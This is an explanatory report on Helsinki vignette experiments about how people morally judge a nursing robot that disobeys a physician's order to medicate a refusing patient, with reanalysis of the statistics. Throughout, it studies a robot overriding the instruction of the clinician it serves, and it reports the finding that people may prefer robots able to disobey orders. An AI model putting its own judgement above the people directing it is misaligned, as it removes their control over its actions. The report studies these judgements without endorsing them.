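# Moral judgements of healthcare robots that disobey a physician to respect a patient's refusal

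## The dilemma: a refusing patient, a physician's order and a robot

Healthcare robots help to look after patients, and psychologists have begun to study how people judge them when a clinician's instruction conflicts with what a patient wants. One such conflict is forced medication, which means giving a drug to a patient who refuses it. A physician orders the drug, and the robot either carries out the order or leaves the patient alone. In this report, "disobedience" means only that the robot doesn't carry out the order, and implies nothing about motives. Most of the evidence on how people judge such disobedience comes from vignettes, short written stories that participants read and then assess.

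*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports a series of experiments at the University of Helsinki based on one story. It is set in 2035 and follows Lena, an experienced 35-year-old nurse at a university hospital in central Finland. Her job obliges her to follow the chief physician's instructions, because failing to do so might endanger patients' lives. One day she is in charge of a reluctant patient in involuntary treatment, where a legal order allows care without the patient's consent. The patient refuses to take their medicine. The chief physician has told Lena that the patient must take it, but she knows from experience that the drug is not absolutely indispensable for the patient's well-being. In one ending, she forces the patient to take the medicine, as instructed. In the other, she defies the physician and respects the patient's will by not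 giving it.

Other participants read about Lena-X, an advanced nursing robot with the same job, patient and order. Its reasons for doubting the medicine come from its database, and it "calculates" that one course of action is better, whereas the human Lena "decides" this. The basic version ends there, without revealing what happens to the patient. Laakasuo and colleagues wanted readers to understand that the medicine would help but that the patient could also recover without it.

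### Autonomy against the patient's good

Laakasuo and colleagues use four standard principles of medical ethics from the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for autonomy (a person able to decide may accept or decline treatment), beneficence (carers should act for the patient's good), non-maleficence (they should avoid doing harm) and justice (they should treat patients fairly). Justice has little bearing on Lena's case. Respect for autonomy favours leaving the patient alone, and beneficence favours giving the medicine, at least if the physician is right about it. Non-maleficence can support either choice, because holding someone down is harmful and so is letting an illness get worse.

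Beauchamp and Childress set no fixed order of priority among their four principles. But in *Relational autonomy with robots*, Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) describe how bioethics has moved towards patient autonomy over fifty years. They note that some scholars regard autonomy's displacement of beneficence as the central principle as the most radical change in the Hippocratic tradition.

People who defend forced medication can also appeal to autonomy. Laakasuo and colleagues point out that treatment may restore a person's ability to run their own life, so overriding a refusal today could leave the patient freer later. They compare the choice to the contrast between utilitarian judgement, which looks to the best overall result, and deontological judgement, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about more good. The comparison fits only partly, because in the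 standard philosophical examples somebody suffers so that other people may live, whereas forced medication is meant to benefit the patient who receives it. That makes it paternalistic. The case for paternalism weakens as the treatment becomes less necessary, and Lena's patient could do without the drug.

This detail also makes people's answers harder to interpret, because the story contains a disagreement about medicine as well as one about rights. Someone who sides with the robot may be defending the patient's right to refuse, or may think that the database is correct and the physician is wrong.

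### When a refusal binds clinicians

Whether a patient's refusal is decisive depends first on decision-making capacity, the ability to understand the information relevant to a choice, weigh it and communicate a decision. Capacity is specific to a decision and a time, so the same person may be able to decide about a tablet but not about an operation. In ordinary medicine, an adult with capacity may refuse a treatment that would help, and the clinician must then find another that the patient accepts or give none. According to EU-healthcare.fi's *If the patient cannot decide on their treatment*, a Finnish guide for patients, staff must follow a patient's earlier statement about treatment, including a refusal, if they can reliably verify it. Relatives cannot forbid a treatment that the patient needs to avoid a risk to life or health.

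Different rules apply to involuntary treatment. Under Finland's *Mental Health Act* (1990; unofficial English translation published by the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health), a physician may order an adult into a psychiatric hospital against their will only if the person has a diagnosed mental illness, leaving it untreated would make it considerably worse or severely endanger the health or safety of the patient or others, and no other mental health service would be adequate. The patient keeps some choices after the order. Staff must still provide care "as far as possible, in mutual understanding", and may treat the mental illness only with medically acceptable methods, and only if not using them would seriously jeopardise the health and safety of the patient or others. Within those limits, the attending physician decides which treatments to give regardless of the patient's will, and whether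 staff may hold the patient down to give them.

The translation includes amendments only up to 2010, according to Finlex, the Finnish state's database of legislation, so details may have changed since. The Council of Europe's *Communication from Finland* (2021) describes a later safeguard, under which staff must always enter medication in the patient's record and the patient may complain to a regional state agency.

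Lena's patient is already in involuntary treatment, so the refusal alone does not bind the hospital, and only a physician can decide to override it. But the physician may do so only if omitting the drug would seriously jeopardise someone's health, and Lena's experience gives reason to doubt that it would. Her experience does not prove this, because a drug that is not "absolutely indispensable" may still be risky to leave out. The story also leaves open whether the patient has capacity, which a person under a psychiatric order may have or lack. Participants can imagine either a lucid patient with a reasoned objection or someone in acute psychosis, and many people would answer differently for the two.

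The law in England and Wales is about to give more weight to refusals by patients who have capacity. The *Mental Health Act 2025* became law on 18 December 2025, and its section 13 creates a new section 57A, which covers medicine for detained patients who have capacity and have not consented, or who lack capacity but had validly refused the treatment in advance. Clinicians may give such medicine only for a "compelling reason". A second doctor must certify in writing that the treatment is appropriate, after consulting a nurse and another professional who is neither a nurse nor a doctor. Urgent cases have their own exemption. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) mentions a further safeguard, a checklist under which clinicians must consider the patient's wishes, involve the patient in the decision and consult people close to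 them.

A "compelling reason" can be simply that no alternative treatment exists or that the patient has also refused every alternative, so a capable patient who declines everything may still be given medicine by force. The refusal does require a search for a treatment the patient would accept. According to the official text as it stood in April 2026, the section had not come into force. Until it does, the older rules apply, and the statutory safeguard for medication begins only after three months, which the law firm DAC Beachcroft calls the "3 month rule".

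### Human nurses under orders

Neither country's law leaves the decision with the nurse at the bedside, but the nurse usually has to carry it out. Seidlein and Jöbges (2025) interviewed 14 nurses and 16 physicians from 20 German intensive care units for *It’s really about something!*, a study of how staff influence patients' will. Non-invasive ventilation, which supports breathing through a tightly fitting mask or helmet without a tube in the windpipe, came up in 28 of the 30 interviews. Many patients find it frightening, but nurses have to get the mask on when a physician decides a patient needs it.

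A nurse whom the study calls Emily remembered standing beside a patient who was refusing treatment and wanting the team to reconsider together. She was told that he had to have the treatment, full stop. Another nurse, Vincent, described a patient who tried to tear off the mask until staff restrained and later sedated her. He also recalled, still with goose bumps, a woman who afterwards thanked the senior physician for not following what the nurses had understood to be her wishes. Such gratitude left staff unsure when overriding a patient is justified, understandably, since patients can express it only after the decision has been made and only if they survive.

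Interviewees admitted to using threats, lies and physical restraint, but they also described a good deal of bargaining. One nurse would let a patient skip one of three breathing sessions in return for doing the other two, and another offered to help patients to the edge of the bed, where breathing is easier. The participants were volunteers who answered a poster, so the interviews cannot establish how common such conflicts are. The Helsinki story is much simpler than these accounts, because Lena cannot wait an hour, offer a smaller step or fetch the physician back to the ward.

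Professional ethics gives a nurse some reason to side with the patient. Under the International Council of Nurses' code of ethics, a nurse's primary professional responsibility is to the people who need care, whereas the vignette mentions only Lena's obligation to the chief physician. The best-known test of how far nurses act on this responsibility under pressure is a 1966 field experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, conducted in a real workplace with nurses who did not know they were taking part.

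According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher posing as an unfamiliar "Dr Smith" telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug, "Astroten". The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. Hospital rules forbade giving medication on instructions given by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form in about ten minutes. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the dose. The pills were inert, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before any pills reached a patient.

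Interviews afterwards showed that about half of the 21 nurses had not noticed the overdose, so their behaviour reflects a failure to check as much as deference. The rest had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Compliance also depended heavily on the circumstances. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses, using a real physician's name and a familiar drug, Valium, and allowed them to consult colleagues. Only 2 prepared to give the overdose. Rank and Jacobson changed all three conditions at once, so their study cannot show which one mattered. In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, half of 48 paediatric resuscitation teams followed a senior physician's incorrect drug order.

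These studies bear on deference to physicians but not on respect for autonomy, because no patient in them had refused anything. Hofling's team also gave a written version of the scenario to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse the order. The difference between these answers and what nurses did when they received the order is a warning for research that relies on stories. The comparison is rough, though, because the readers worked at another hospital, most were still students, and no impatient doctor was waiting on the line. The warning may also apply less to Helsinki participants, who judge what somebody else has done rather than predict their own conduct.

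### What care robots do in 2026

*When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) defines a care robot as a technological device that forms part of care practices and assists healthcare staff. Its examples include the da Vinci system, which assists surgeons, the TUG, which carries sheets and medications around a hospital, machines for stroke rehabilitation, and robots that remind patients to take their medication. The reminder robots are the most similar to Lena-X, and patients are free to ignore their reminders.

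Robots in trials described in 2026 have similarly limited powers. Vallès-Peris and colleagues observed a feeding robot, Nyam, at a public hospital in Barcelona that specialises in geriatric and palliative care. Nine patients with severe upper-body mobility problems ate yogurt from its spoon, five times each. Patients started each spoonful by pressing a button in one version and by looking at the sensors in another, so they could decline food by doing nothing. A magnet holds the spoon so that it comes away in a collision, and the arm stops when the force on it passes a set limit. The hospital team excluded people with dementia or delirium, whose refusals are often the hardest to interpret. The researchers say that everyday use of assistive robots outside laboratories and trials is still limited.

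IO+'s *First AI robot clinician is tested on skills in Dutch hospital* (2026) covers a pilot of Furhat, a talking robot head with an animated face projected onto a translucent mask. It gave medical information to 21 patients with osteoarthritis, who found it pleasant and generally trusted what it told them, but trusted medical staff more. The seven professionals who tried it thought it could be useful for informing patients, and the article adds that moral decisions should stay with humans.

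None of these machines gives medicine by force or has to weigh a physician's order against a patient's refusal. To do what Lena-X does, a robot would need to recognise a refusal, assess whether the drug was necessary and, in the ending where it medicates the patient by force, overpower a struggling person without injuring them. Participants in the Helsinki experiments were therefore judging a fictional machine, and had little to rely on except the text and their general ideas about robots.

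People also disagree about whether anyone should build such a robot. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe distinguish goal-directed activities, which aim at a result outside the activity, from practice-oriented ones, whose value lies largely in how people carry them out. They think it is permissible to give robots the goal-directed part of care. Giving medicine looks goal-directed if the only aim is to get a drug into the body. But when they discuss lifting a patient out of bed, they observe that such moments also build trust, which affects whether the patient will later be willing to take medicine. By that reasoning, forcing medication on a patient may get the drug into the body but make the patient less willing to take the next dose.

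### How a vignette experiment works

A vignette experiment changes a few details of a story, called factors, and holds the rest constant. The first Helsinki experiment varied whether the nurse was a human or a robot and whether the nurse forced the medicine on the patient or left the patient unmedicated, which made four versions. The researchers recruited 135 adults at a public library in Espoo, near Helsinki, and sat them at laptops behind office partitions, with headphones playing soft noise. Each participant read one version and then answered questions about the nurse's conduct.

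A computer randomly assigned each participant to one of the four versions of the story. Some participants probably distrusted robots and others probably had bad memories of hospitals, and random assignment spreads such people across the groups. If the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would readily produce, the researchers can attribute the difference to the version of the story. With about 34 readers per version, chance can still leave the groups somewhat uneven, and the team later repeated the comparison with other samples, the largest of 981 people.

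The analysis looks for main effects and interactions. A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across the levels of the other. An interaction exists when the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Some invented approval scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, illustrate the distinction.

| Invented average approval | Leaves the patient alone | Forces the medicine |
|---|---|---|
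| Human nurse | 5 | 4 |
| Robot nurse | 5 | 3 |

Across both nurses, approval in the table averages 5 for leaving the patient alone and 3.5 for forcing the medicine, a main effect of 1.5 points. Across both decisions, the human averages 4.5 and the robot 4, a main effect of half a point. The two nurses score the same when they leave the patient alone, so the half-point effect is not evidence of a general dislike of robot nurses. Forcing the medicine lowers approval by 1 point for the human and 2 for the robot, and the difference between those two drops is the interaction. The first Helsinki experiment found a similar general pattern.

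Random assignment supports conclusions about the versions as written, but these differ in more than one respect at a time. The human nurse has experience and decides, while the robot has a database and calculates, so the wording could explain part of any difference between them. A larger difficulty is that the nurse who disobeys the physician always respects the patient's refusal. People might approve of the disobedience, the respect or both, and comparing the four versions cannot separate these. Another pair of stories could separate them, in which a physician orders staff to leave the patient alone and the nurse either complies or forces the medicine on the patient anyway. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge a related ambiguity in a note. Their results could mean that people tolerate disobedience more readily in a robot, but the researchers prefer to read them as harsher judgement of the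 obedient robot, because it always received the lowest approval.

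## How moral approval of the robot is measured

The Helsinki experiments measured approval of the nurse by averaging each participant's answers to ten statements about what the nurse did. In the first experiment, the statements began to appear after the story had been on screen for a minute. They appeared one at a time below the story, so participants could look back at it while answering. Participants rated each statement from 1 ("Completely disagree") to 7 ("Completely agree"). The statements were the same for both nurses, except that "the nursing robot" replaced "the nurse" in the statements about Lena-X.

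### The ten statements

Three of the statements judge the nurse's actions in general: that they were appropriate, that they were morally right and that they were necessary. Two are about the patient's good, saying that the nurse acted in the patient's best interests and did what was best for the patient's health. Only one mentions rights, describing the nurse as respectful of them. The other four are about how the nurse treated the patient. One calls the nurse's actions considerate of the patient's mental well-being, and the other three call them insensitive, offensive towards the patient or inhumane.

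A few of these don't fit the disobedient robot well. Participants can easily judge whether forcing a drug on someone was "necessary", but they may think it was right to leave the patient alone without thinking it was necessary. *Do Cute Nursing Robots Get a Free Pass?* (Lukin, 2020), a Helsinki master's thesis that uses the same story, gives the Finnish word for "inhumane" as *epäinhimillinen*, which adds a negative prefix to an ordinary word for "human". Participants might agree that an action was "un-human" simply because a robot did it. But that would lower the robot's score in both endings, and the robot scored about the same as the human nurse when it left the patient alone, so the wording probably had little effect on the scores.

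### From ten answers to one score

Seven of the ten statements are favourable to the nurse, and the other three (insensitive, offensive, inhumane) are unfavourable. Laakasuo and colleagues say only that higher scores are more positive. The standard way to achieve this is to subtract each answer to an unfavourable statement from 8, so that a 1 becomes a 7 and a 2 becomes a 6. The approval score is then the mean of the ten numbers, and it runs from 1 to 7 with a midpoint of 4.

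Reversal also reduces the effect of participants agreeing with every statement. Someone who answered 7 to everything would score 5.2 instead of 7. The Helsinki scale corrects for this habit only partly, because with five favourable and five unfavourable statements the same person would score 4, the midpoint.

The table shows invented answers from two participants, Aino and Matti, who have both read that Lena-X disobeyed the physician and left the patient unmedicated. Arrows mark the reversed answers.

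| Statement about the robot's conduct | Aino | Matti |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 5 | 6 |
| Morally right | 6 | 5 |
| Necessary | 3 | 5 |
| In the patient's best interests | 3 | 7 |
| Best for the patient's health | 2 | 7 |
| Respectful of the patient's rights | 7 | 4 |
| Considerate of mental well-being | 6 | 4 |
| Insensitive | 2 → 6 | 4 → 4 |
| Offensive towards the patient | 1 → 7 | 3 → 5 |
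| Inhumane | 2 → 6 | 4 → 4 |
| **Average** | **5.1** | **5.1** |

Aino thinks the robot took a risk with the patient's health but was right to respect the refusal. Matti believes the robot's database, thinks the patient was better off without the drug and has no strong view about rights. Aino averages 2.5 and Matti 7 on the two statements about the patient's good, but their approval scores are identical. If the story had said that the drug was essential, Matti would probably have changed his mind, but Aino might not have.

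Laakasuo and colleagues report only the overall average, not results for each statement, so readers can't tell whether participants who sided with the robot reasoned like Aino or like Matti. The average also gives little weight to rights. Changing only the answer to the rights statement, from 1 to 7, would raise a participant's score by just 0.6.

### Whether the ten answers belong together

Averaging makes sense only if the ten answers tend to rise and fall together. Laakasuo and colleagues checked this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that could explain the correlations among many answers. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation in the answers it captures. In the usual calculation, the eigenvalues for ten statements add up to ten, so a factor with an eigenvalue of 1 captures only as much variation as a single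 statement contributes.

The first eigenvalue was 4.7, nearly half of the total. A common rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1. The Helsinki team used a threshold of 1.1, and only one factor exceeded it. As a check, they also ran a two-factor analysis and looked at the loadings, which work much like correlations and show how closely each statement is related to each factor. Ignoring signs, every loading on the first factor was above 0.57 and every loading on the second was below 0.48.

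These results support using a single score, but about half of the variation lies outside the first factor. Much of that may be noise, but some could reflect a real difference between, for example, caring about rights and caring about health. The paper doesn't report whether the team rotated the two-factor solution, which would redistribute the loadings to make separate clusters of statements easier to see. Without rotation, the first factor tends to capture what all the statements share, so every statement may load most strongly on it even when clusters exist.

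The team also reports Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the statements rank the participants. For *k* statements the formula is:

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single answers / variance of their total)

If the answers were unrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the separate variances and alpha would be 0. As the answers correlate more strongly, the total varies more and alpha approaches 1. Alpha was 0.89 in the first experiment and 0.89 or 0.90 in the later ones where it was reported, which is high by the usual standards. For ten statements with similar variances, an alpha of 0.89 means the average correlation between pairs of statements is about 0.45.

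A high alpha doesn't prove that a scale measures one thing. If five of the ten statements correlated at 0.6 with one another, the other five did the same, and correlations between the two sets were only 0.3, alpha would still be 0.88. Factor analysis would show the split, because the second eigenvalue would be 1.9, so the two checks are more informative together. Neither is possible with a single question, which is the reason Laakasuo and colleagues give for using several statements. They add that unreliable measures make real differences harder to detect.

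The choice of statements can still affect the result. Lukin analysed what appears to be the same library sample, since the number of participants, the number of women and the average age all match. She started with 20 statements, removed four after a factor analysis and averaged the other 16, which included the claims that the nurse "is trustworthy" and "should be fired". Alpha rose to 0.92, but the interaction between the type of nurse and the decision became weaker. Its F value, which compares the differences between groups with the spread of scores within them, was 3.06, against 4.93 with the ten statements. The conventional threshold for statistical significance in a sample of this size is about 3.9, so the interaction was significant only on the ten-statement scale. Later Helsinki experiments found the interaction again with the ten statements and new participants, so the first result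 is unlikely to have been due to chance. They don't show whether the 16-statement scale would also have detected it.

### Right, permissible, blameworthy, trustworthy

None of the ten statements is about blame, trust or whether a robot should be making such decisions at all. The University of Helsinki's press release on the research, *Can robots have morals?*, nevertheless describes the findings in terms of trust, reporting that people accept forced medication by human nurses but that "this trust does not extend to nursing robots". The researchers did collect answers about trust, but they kept them for a separate publication and did not include them in the approval score.

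Rightness and permissibility are the hardest pair to separate. A judgement of rightness is about what this agent did in this situation and why, while a judgement of permissibility is about what the rules allow anyone in that position to do. A participant may accept a rule that nurses must follow the chief physician's orders and still think that Lena-X was right to break it for this patient.

*Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of research, treats permissibility and wrongness as different kinds of judgement. It cites an experiment with a trolley dilemma, in which switching a runaway train to another track saves several people but kills one. In one group, 65% said switching was permissible. In another group, whose members had read what the agent decided, 49% called switching wrong, compared with the 35% or so expected if "wrong" simply meant "not permissible". People explained their judgements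 of permissibility mostly by good or bad consequences, and their judgements of wrongness more by norms and by what the agent was thinking.

Other studies in the same review found almost no difference between ratings of wrongness, permissibility and blame. Malle suspects that they missed a difference because they asked about acts already performed and used graded scales, while people usually treat permissibility as a yes-or-no question. The Helsinki scale is also graded and also asks about an act already performed, so its participants' answers might not show a distinction between right and permitted acts even if they made one. Some participants may also have read "appropriate" to mean "allowed".

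According to Malle, people blaming an agent consider whether it caused the outcome, whether it acted intentionally and for good reasons, and whether it could have prevented what happened. Outcomes therefore tend to affect blame more than they affect judgements of wrongness. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, extend the point to punishment, praise and judgements of character, which also differ in how much weight people give to outcomes and to the agent's state of mind. A participant could think that Lena-X acted wrongly but blame the physician, or the hospital that bought the robot. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) also distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility.

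Some people reject the question of how much blame a machine deserves. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), gave 633 people a story about a runaway train in a coal mine, with a human, a robot or a stationary AI system at the switch. Participants said whether the decision was morally wrong, rated how much blame the agent deserved and explained both answers. In their explanations, 16.9% rejected artificial agents as targets of wrongness judgements and 35.5% as targets of blame. Many of those who rejected blame set the slider to zero, so the average understated how much the other participants blamed the machine. The paper's main finding, a difference in how people blame humans and mechanical-looking robots, did not appear in the second of its three experiments. In all three, participants were more reluctant to blame machines than to call their actions wrong.

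Comparing results across the wider literature may be difficult for similar reasons. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), which applies Malle's categories to AI, observes that most research on AI conduct covers wrongness and blame. If a robot gets little blame in one experiment and low approval in another, the results don't necessarily contradict each other.

Trust concerns future behaviour, and it can differ from blame for a past act. In the first coal-mine experiment, participants blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, yet rated him as more trustworthy and intelligent when he diverted it. A patient might likewise approve of what Lena-X did but not want to depend on it, fearing that next time it would withhold an important drug. This is a reason to measure trust separately, as the Portuguese experiment in *Ethics 4.0* (2023) did, along with warmth and competence.

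### Approving a decision by an unfit decision-maker

Fitness to decide concerns authority, meaning whether anyone should leave such choices to a machine. In their 2018 experiments, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people generally dislike machines making moral decisions, but people may still hold machines to moral standards. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes earlier research in which people credited AI systems with a moderate degree of moral agency, the capacity to do right and wrong, and judged that they had done wrong in cases such as racist parole decisions.

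Laakasuo and colleagues suggest one reason why people judge robots even when they doubt the robots' fitness as moral agents. According to the theory of dyadic morality, people who see a moral violation are more inclined to perceive an agent who intended it and a victim who felt it. A story in which a robot forces medicine on a patient might therefore make readers see the robot as more capable of intention than they otherwise would.

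They also compare the robot to a child. Few people would give a child authority over serious moral decisions, but if a child had to make one and harm followed, they would probably judge the child leniently. So people who doubt that a decision-maker is fit to decide won't necessarily judge it more harshly. The analogy is imperfect, because leniency towards a child may mean only that people blame the child less, not that they think the decision was good. But people can still recognise a good decision by an unqualified decision-maker.

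The two judgements cover different ranges of cases. To judge whether Lena-X is fit for this authority, a participant has to consider all the patients it might treat, including those its database is wrong about, and whether anyone could correct it in time. The decision in the story involves only one patient, who could recover without the drug. A participant could rate that decision 6 out of 7 and still not want robots to make such choices.

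Doubts about a robot's fitness to decide could even increase approval of the disobedient robot. Someone who thinks no machine should decide to use force on a patient has a reason to prefer the robot that uses none, particularly if a human can reconsider the treatment the next day. Someone else with the same doubts may want the robot to obey, because then the physician has made the decision. Their approval scores would differ even though they agree that the robot is unfit to decide.

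## Disobeying and obeying robots compared with human nurses

In the first Helsinki experiment, participants approved of the robot nurse less than the human nurse when the nurse forced the medicine on the patient, but about equally when the nurse disobeyed the physician and respected the patient's refusal. When people judge the same act differently depending on whether a robot or a human does it, psychologists call the difference a human–robot asymmetry. Its cause here is hard to identify because participants would give similar scores whether they liked robots that disobey or disliked robots that use force.

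### The first experiment

Laakasuo and colleagues call this experiment Study 2 because it followed interviews with care-home residents. The 135 library visitors were aged 18 to 80, with an average age of 37, and 56 were women. They had approached a table with a sign inviting people to take part in psychological research. Neither they nor the research assistants knew which version of the story the computer would assign.

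Overall, participants approved of the robot less than the human (F = 5.22, p = 0.02), and of forcing the medicine less than leaving the patient unmedicated (F = 9.51, p = 0.002). The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the factor had no effect. These overall differences are misleading on their own, because the difference between robot and human depended on what the nurse did (interaction F = 4.93, p = 0.02). The robot scored 0.97 points lower than the human among participants who read about forced medication (F = 10.42, p = 0.001), but the paper reports no difference among those who read that the nurse left the patient unmedicated.

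The 0.97-point gap has a standard error of about 0.30 (0.97 divided by the square root of its F value), which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.6 points. The gap might be modest or very large, but it is unlikely to be zero.

If the four groups were about equal in size, the printed F values also suggest that forcing the medicine lowered the robot's rating by roughly 1.1 points and the human's by only about 0.2. The human's drop is well within what chance could produce in a sample this small. Nearly all of the effect in this experiment comes from the robot's ratings, although Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people find forced medication less acceptable than disobedience whether the nurse is human or robot.

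The published tests can't support the claim in the University of Helsinki's press release that people accept forced medication by human nurses. They compare ratings of the human and robot nurses with each other, not with the midpoint of the scale. Average ratings of 4.9 for the human and 3.9 for the robot would give the same gap as 3.9 and 2.9, but in the second case participants would on balance have disapproved of both.

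### The gap across the series

The team found the gap again in every later experiment. The table shows how many points lower the robot scored than the human for forced medication, with 95% intervals calculated from the reported F values. The last column shows the gap divided by six, the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores.

| Experiment and version of the story | Participants | Gap | 95% interval | Share of range |
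|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 135 | 0.97 | 0.38 to 1.56 | 16% |
| Study 3, competent nurse | 981 in all | 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.85 | 10% |
| Study 3, incompetent nurse | as above | 0.68 | 0.41 to 0.95 | 11% |
| Study 3B, likeable nurse | 403 in all | 0.85 | 0.43 to 1.27 | 14% |
| Study 4, patient lives | 267 in all | 0.56 | 0.04 to 1.08 | 9% |
| Study 4, patient dies | as above | 0.70 | 0.19 to 1.21 | 12% |
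| Study 5, human or AI physician | 500 | 1.44 | 0.88 to 2.00 | 24% |

The figure of 1.44 for Study 5 is probably twice what it should be. In every other row, the gap and its F value imply that scores within a group had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.2 points. For Study 5 they imply about 2.3, although participants answered the same ten statements. Half of the participants there read about a human physician and half about an AI one. If 1.44 is the sum of the gaps in the two halves, the average gap is 0.72, or 12% of the range, and the standard deviation is 1.1, similar to the other rows. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't explain how the team calculated the figure.

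On that reading, every later estimate is smaller than the first. This is common when the first experiment is small, because only an unusually large difference is likely to reach significance in it. Laakasuo and colleagues had planned for about 130 people, which they thought would give a 70% chance of detecting a difference of about half a point. (A footnote gives the observed difference as 1.2, but the results section has 0.97.) The large online Study 3, whose plan the team registered in advance, gives the most precise estimates, averaging a little over 0.6. A gap of that size would result if everyone who read about the robot marked six of the ten statements one step less favourably.

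### Checking the effect sizes

The paper also reports partial eta squared for each effect. This is the share of the variation in scores that an effect accounts for, once the other effects in the analysis have been set aside. For effects like these, which compare two levels of each factor, it follows from the F value:

partial η² = F / (F + error degrees of freedom)

The error degrees of freedom are the number of participants minus the number of groups, so Study 2 has 135 − 4 = 131. Its interaction therefore gives 4.93 / (4.93 + 131), or 0.036.

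| Effect | F | Error degrees of freedom | Printed | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, nurse × decision | 4.93 | 131 | 0.03 | 0.036 |
| Study 3, nurse × decision | 22.90 | 973 | 0.02 | 0.023 |
| Study 3B, nurse × decision | 45.70 | 397 | 0.10 | 0.103 |
| Study 4, nurse × decision | 9.14 | 259 | 0.03 | 0.034 |
| Study 5, nurse × decision | 30.95 | 492 | 0.06 | 0.059 |
| Study 3, competence | 88.19 | 973 | 0.20 | 0.083 |

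Most of the printed effect sizes match their F values, apart from small rounding differences. The clear exception is the effect of describing the nurse as competent or incompetent in Study 3, which is printed as 0.20 but comes to about 0.08 when calculated from the F value. The mistake may be in the F value. When groups are about equal in size, R², the share of variation that the whole analysis explains, can be calculated from the F values for all the effects. The result is within about 0.01 of the printed R² in the other experiments, but in Study 3 it is 0.17, while the paper reports 0.28. A competence effect of 0.20 would raise it to 0.27. The raw data would show which value is wrong. The discrepancy doesn't affect the gap for forced medication, which the paper tests separately.

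The interaction accounts for 2% to 10% of the variation in ratings. People who read the same version of the story still disagreed a great deal, and many participants will have rated the obedient robot higher than others rated the obedient human.

### Whether the two disobeying nurses scored the same

Study 2 found no significant difference between the disobeying robot and the disobeying human, but it may have had too few participants to detect one. Only about 34 people read each version. The two received nearly identical ratings, but the uncertainty extends about 0.6 points in either direction, so the study could have missed a real difference as large as the 0.56 or 0.58 points that later experiments found for forced medication.

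Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two averages are practically equal. They choose in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then check that the whole interval for the observed difference lies within that distance of zero. Laakasuo and colleagues don't report an equivalence test, but the F values in their larger experiments allow a rough check. With equal groups, the F values for the type of nurse and the interaction have the same sum as the F values for the gap between robot and human nurses in forced medication and in disobedience.

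In Study 3, this calculation gives a disobedience gap of about zero, give or take 0.2 points. This is better evidence of equality, but the figure averages over competent and incompetent nurses, so opposite gaps for the two could cancel out.

In Study 5, by contrast, participants appear to have approved of the disobeying robot more than the disobeying human, by roughly 0.4 points. The two F values sum to 33.41, and the forced-medication gap accounts for 25.34 of that. This leaves about 8 for disobedience, which is above the significance threshold of about 3.9, and the direction of the other effects implies that the difference favours the robot. The paper reports no significant difference here, which is hard to reconcile with its own table. The same calculation for Study 3B, an experiment in the appendix, puts the disobeying robot ahead by at least half a point.

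These are reconstructions, and unequal groups could shift them somewhat. They suggest that the pattern in the first experiment may not hold across the whole series. In that experiment, people judged the robot more harshly than the human nurse for using force, but otherwise judged the two alike.

### Liking disobedience or disliking force

In their abstract, Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots "capable of disobeying orders in favour of abstract moral principles". The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019), a commentary on an early version of the paper, similarly suggested that people may find disobedience to protect patient autonomy more acceptable in a robot than in a human.

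However, the robot has the same abilities in every story. In both endings, Lena-X compares following the order with defying it and calculates which is better. The obedient robot could have refused, but it chose to use force even though its database indicated that the patient could do without the drug. Its low score therefore can't be a penalty for being unable to disobey. To test how much people value that ability, an experiment would need to compare a robot that carries out every order automatically with one that considers refusing and then obeys. People might even judge the automatic robot more leniently because they see it as a tool that the physician used.

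The comparison with the human nurse is more informative. If people especially valued disobedience in robots, the disobeying robot should score higher than the disobeying human. If they especially objected to robots using force, the robot should score lower than the human only when it obeys and medicates the patient by force. Study 2 and, on average, Study 3 fit an objection to force. Studies 3B and 5 may also show some extra approval for disobedience. The objection to force is better supported, because the robot scored lower than the human for forced medication in every experiment, but scored higher for disobedience in only some, and those higher scores rest on reconstructed figures.

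Laakasuo and colleagues also mention the simpler possibility that people just prefer humane treatment. This would explain why people approve of leaving the patient alone, but not why the decision made so little difference to the human nurse's score in the first experiment, unless participants thought force from a human was less inhumane.

Each participant read only one version, so none compared an obedient robot with a disobedient one. The researchers acknowledge that people might answer differently if asked directly which robot they would prefer. A hospital choosing a robot, or a patient choosing a hospital, would make that comparison.

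### What the story ties together

The story has two features, besides combining disobedience with respect for the patient's refusal, that make the results harder to explain. One is that forcing the medicine is an action, while disobeying is mostly an omission. People often judge a harmful action more severely than a harmful failure to act. The wording of the omission varied slightly: in Study 2, the disobedient nurse "does not give the medication to the patient", while in Study 3 the nurse "does not force the patient to take their medicine", which leaves open whether the nurse keeps offering it. The gap for forced medication appeared with both wordings, but in both cases the nurse could respect the patient without doing anything.

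The patient's involuntary treatment is the other complication. Participants who knew that the law sometimes permits forced medication might think that a human nurse has the authority to give it but a machine does not. They would then be objecting to who used the force, much as they might object to a hospital porter giving an injection. They might also excuse the human because the order was lawful. Nothing in the story indicates whether a robot could count as hospital staff.

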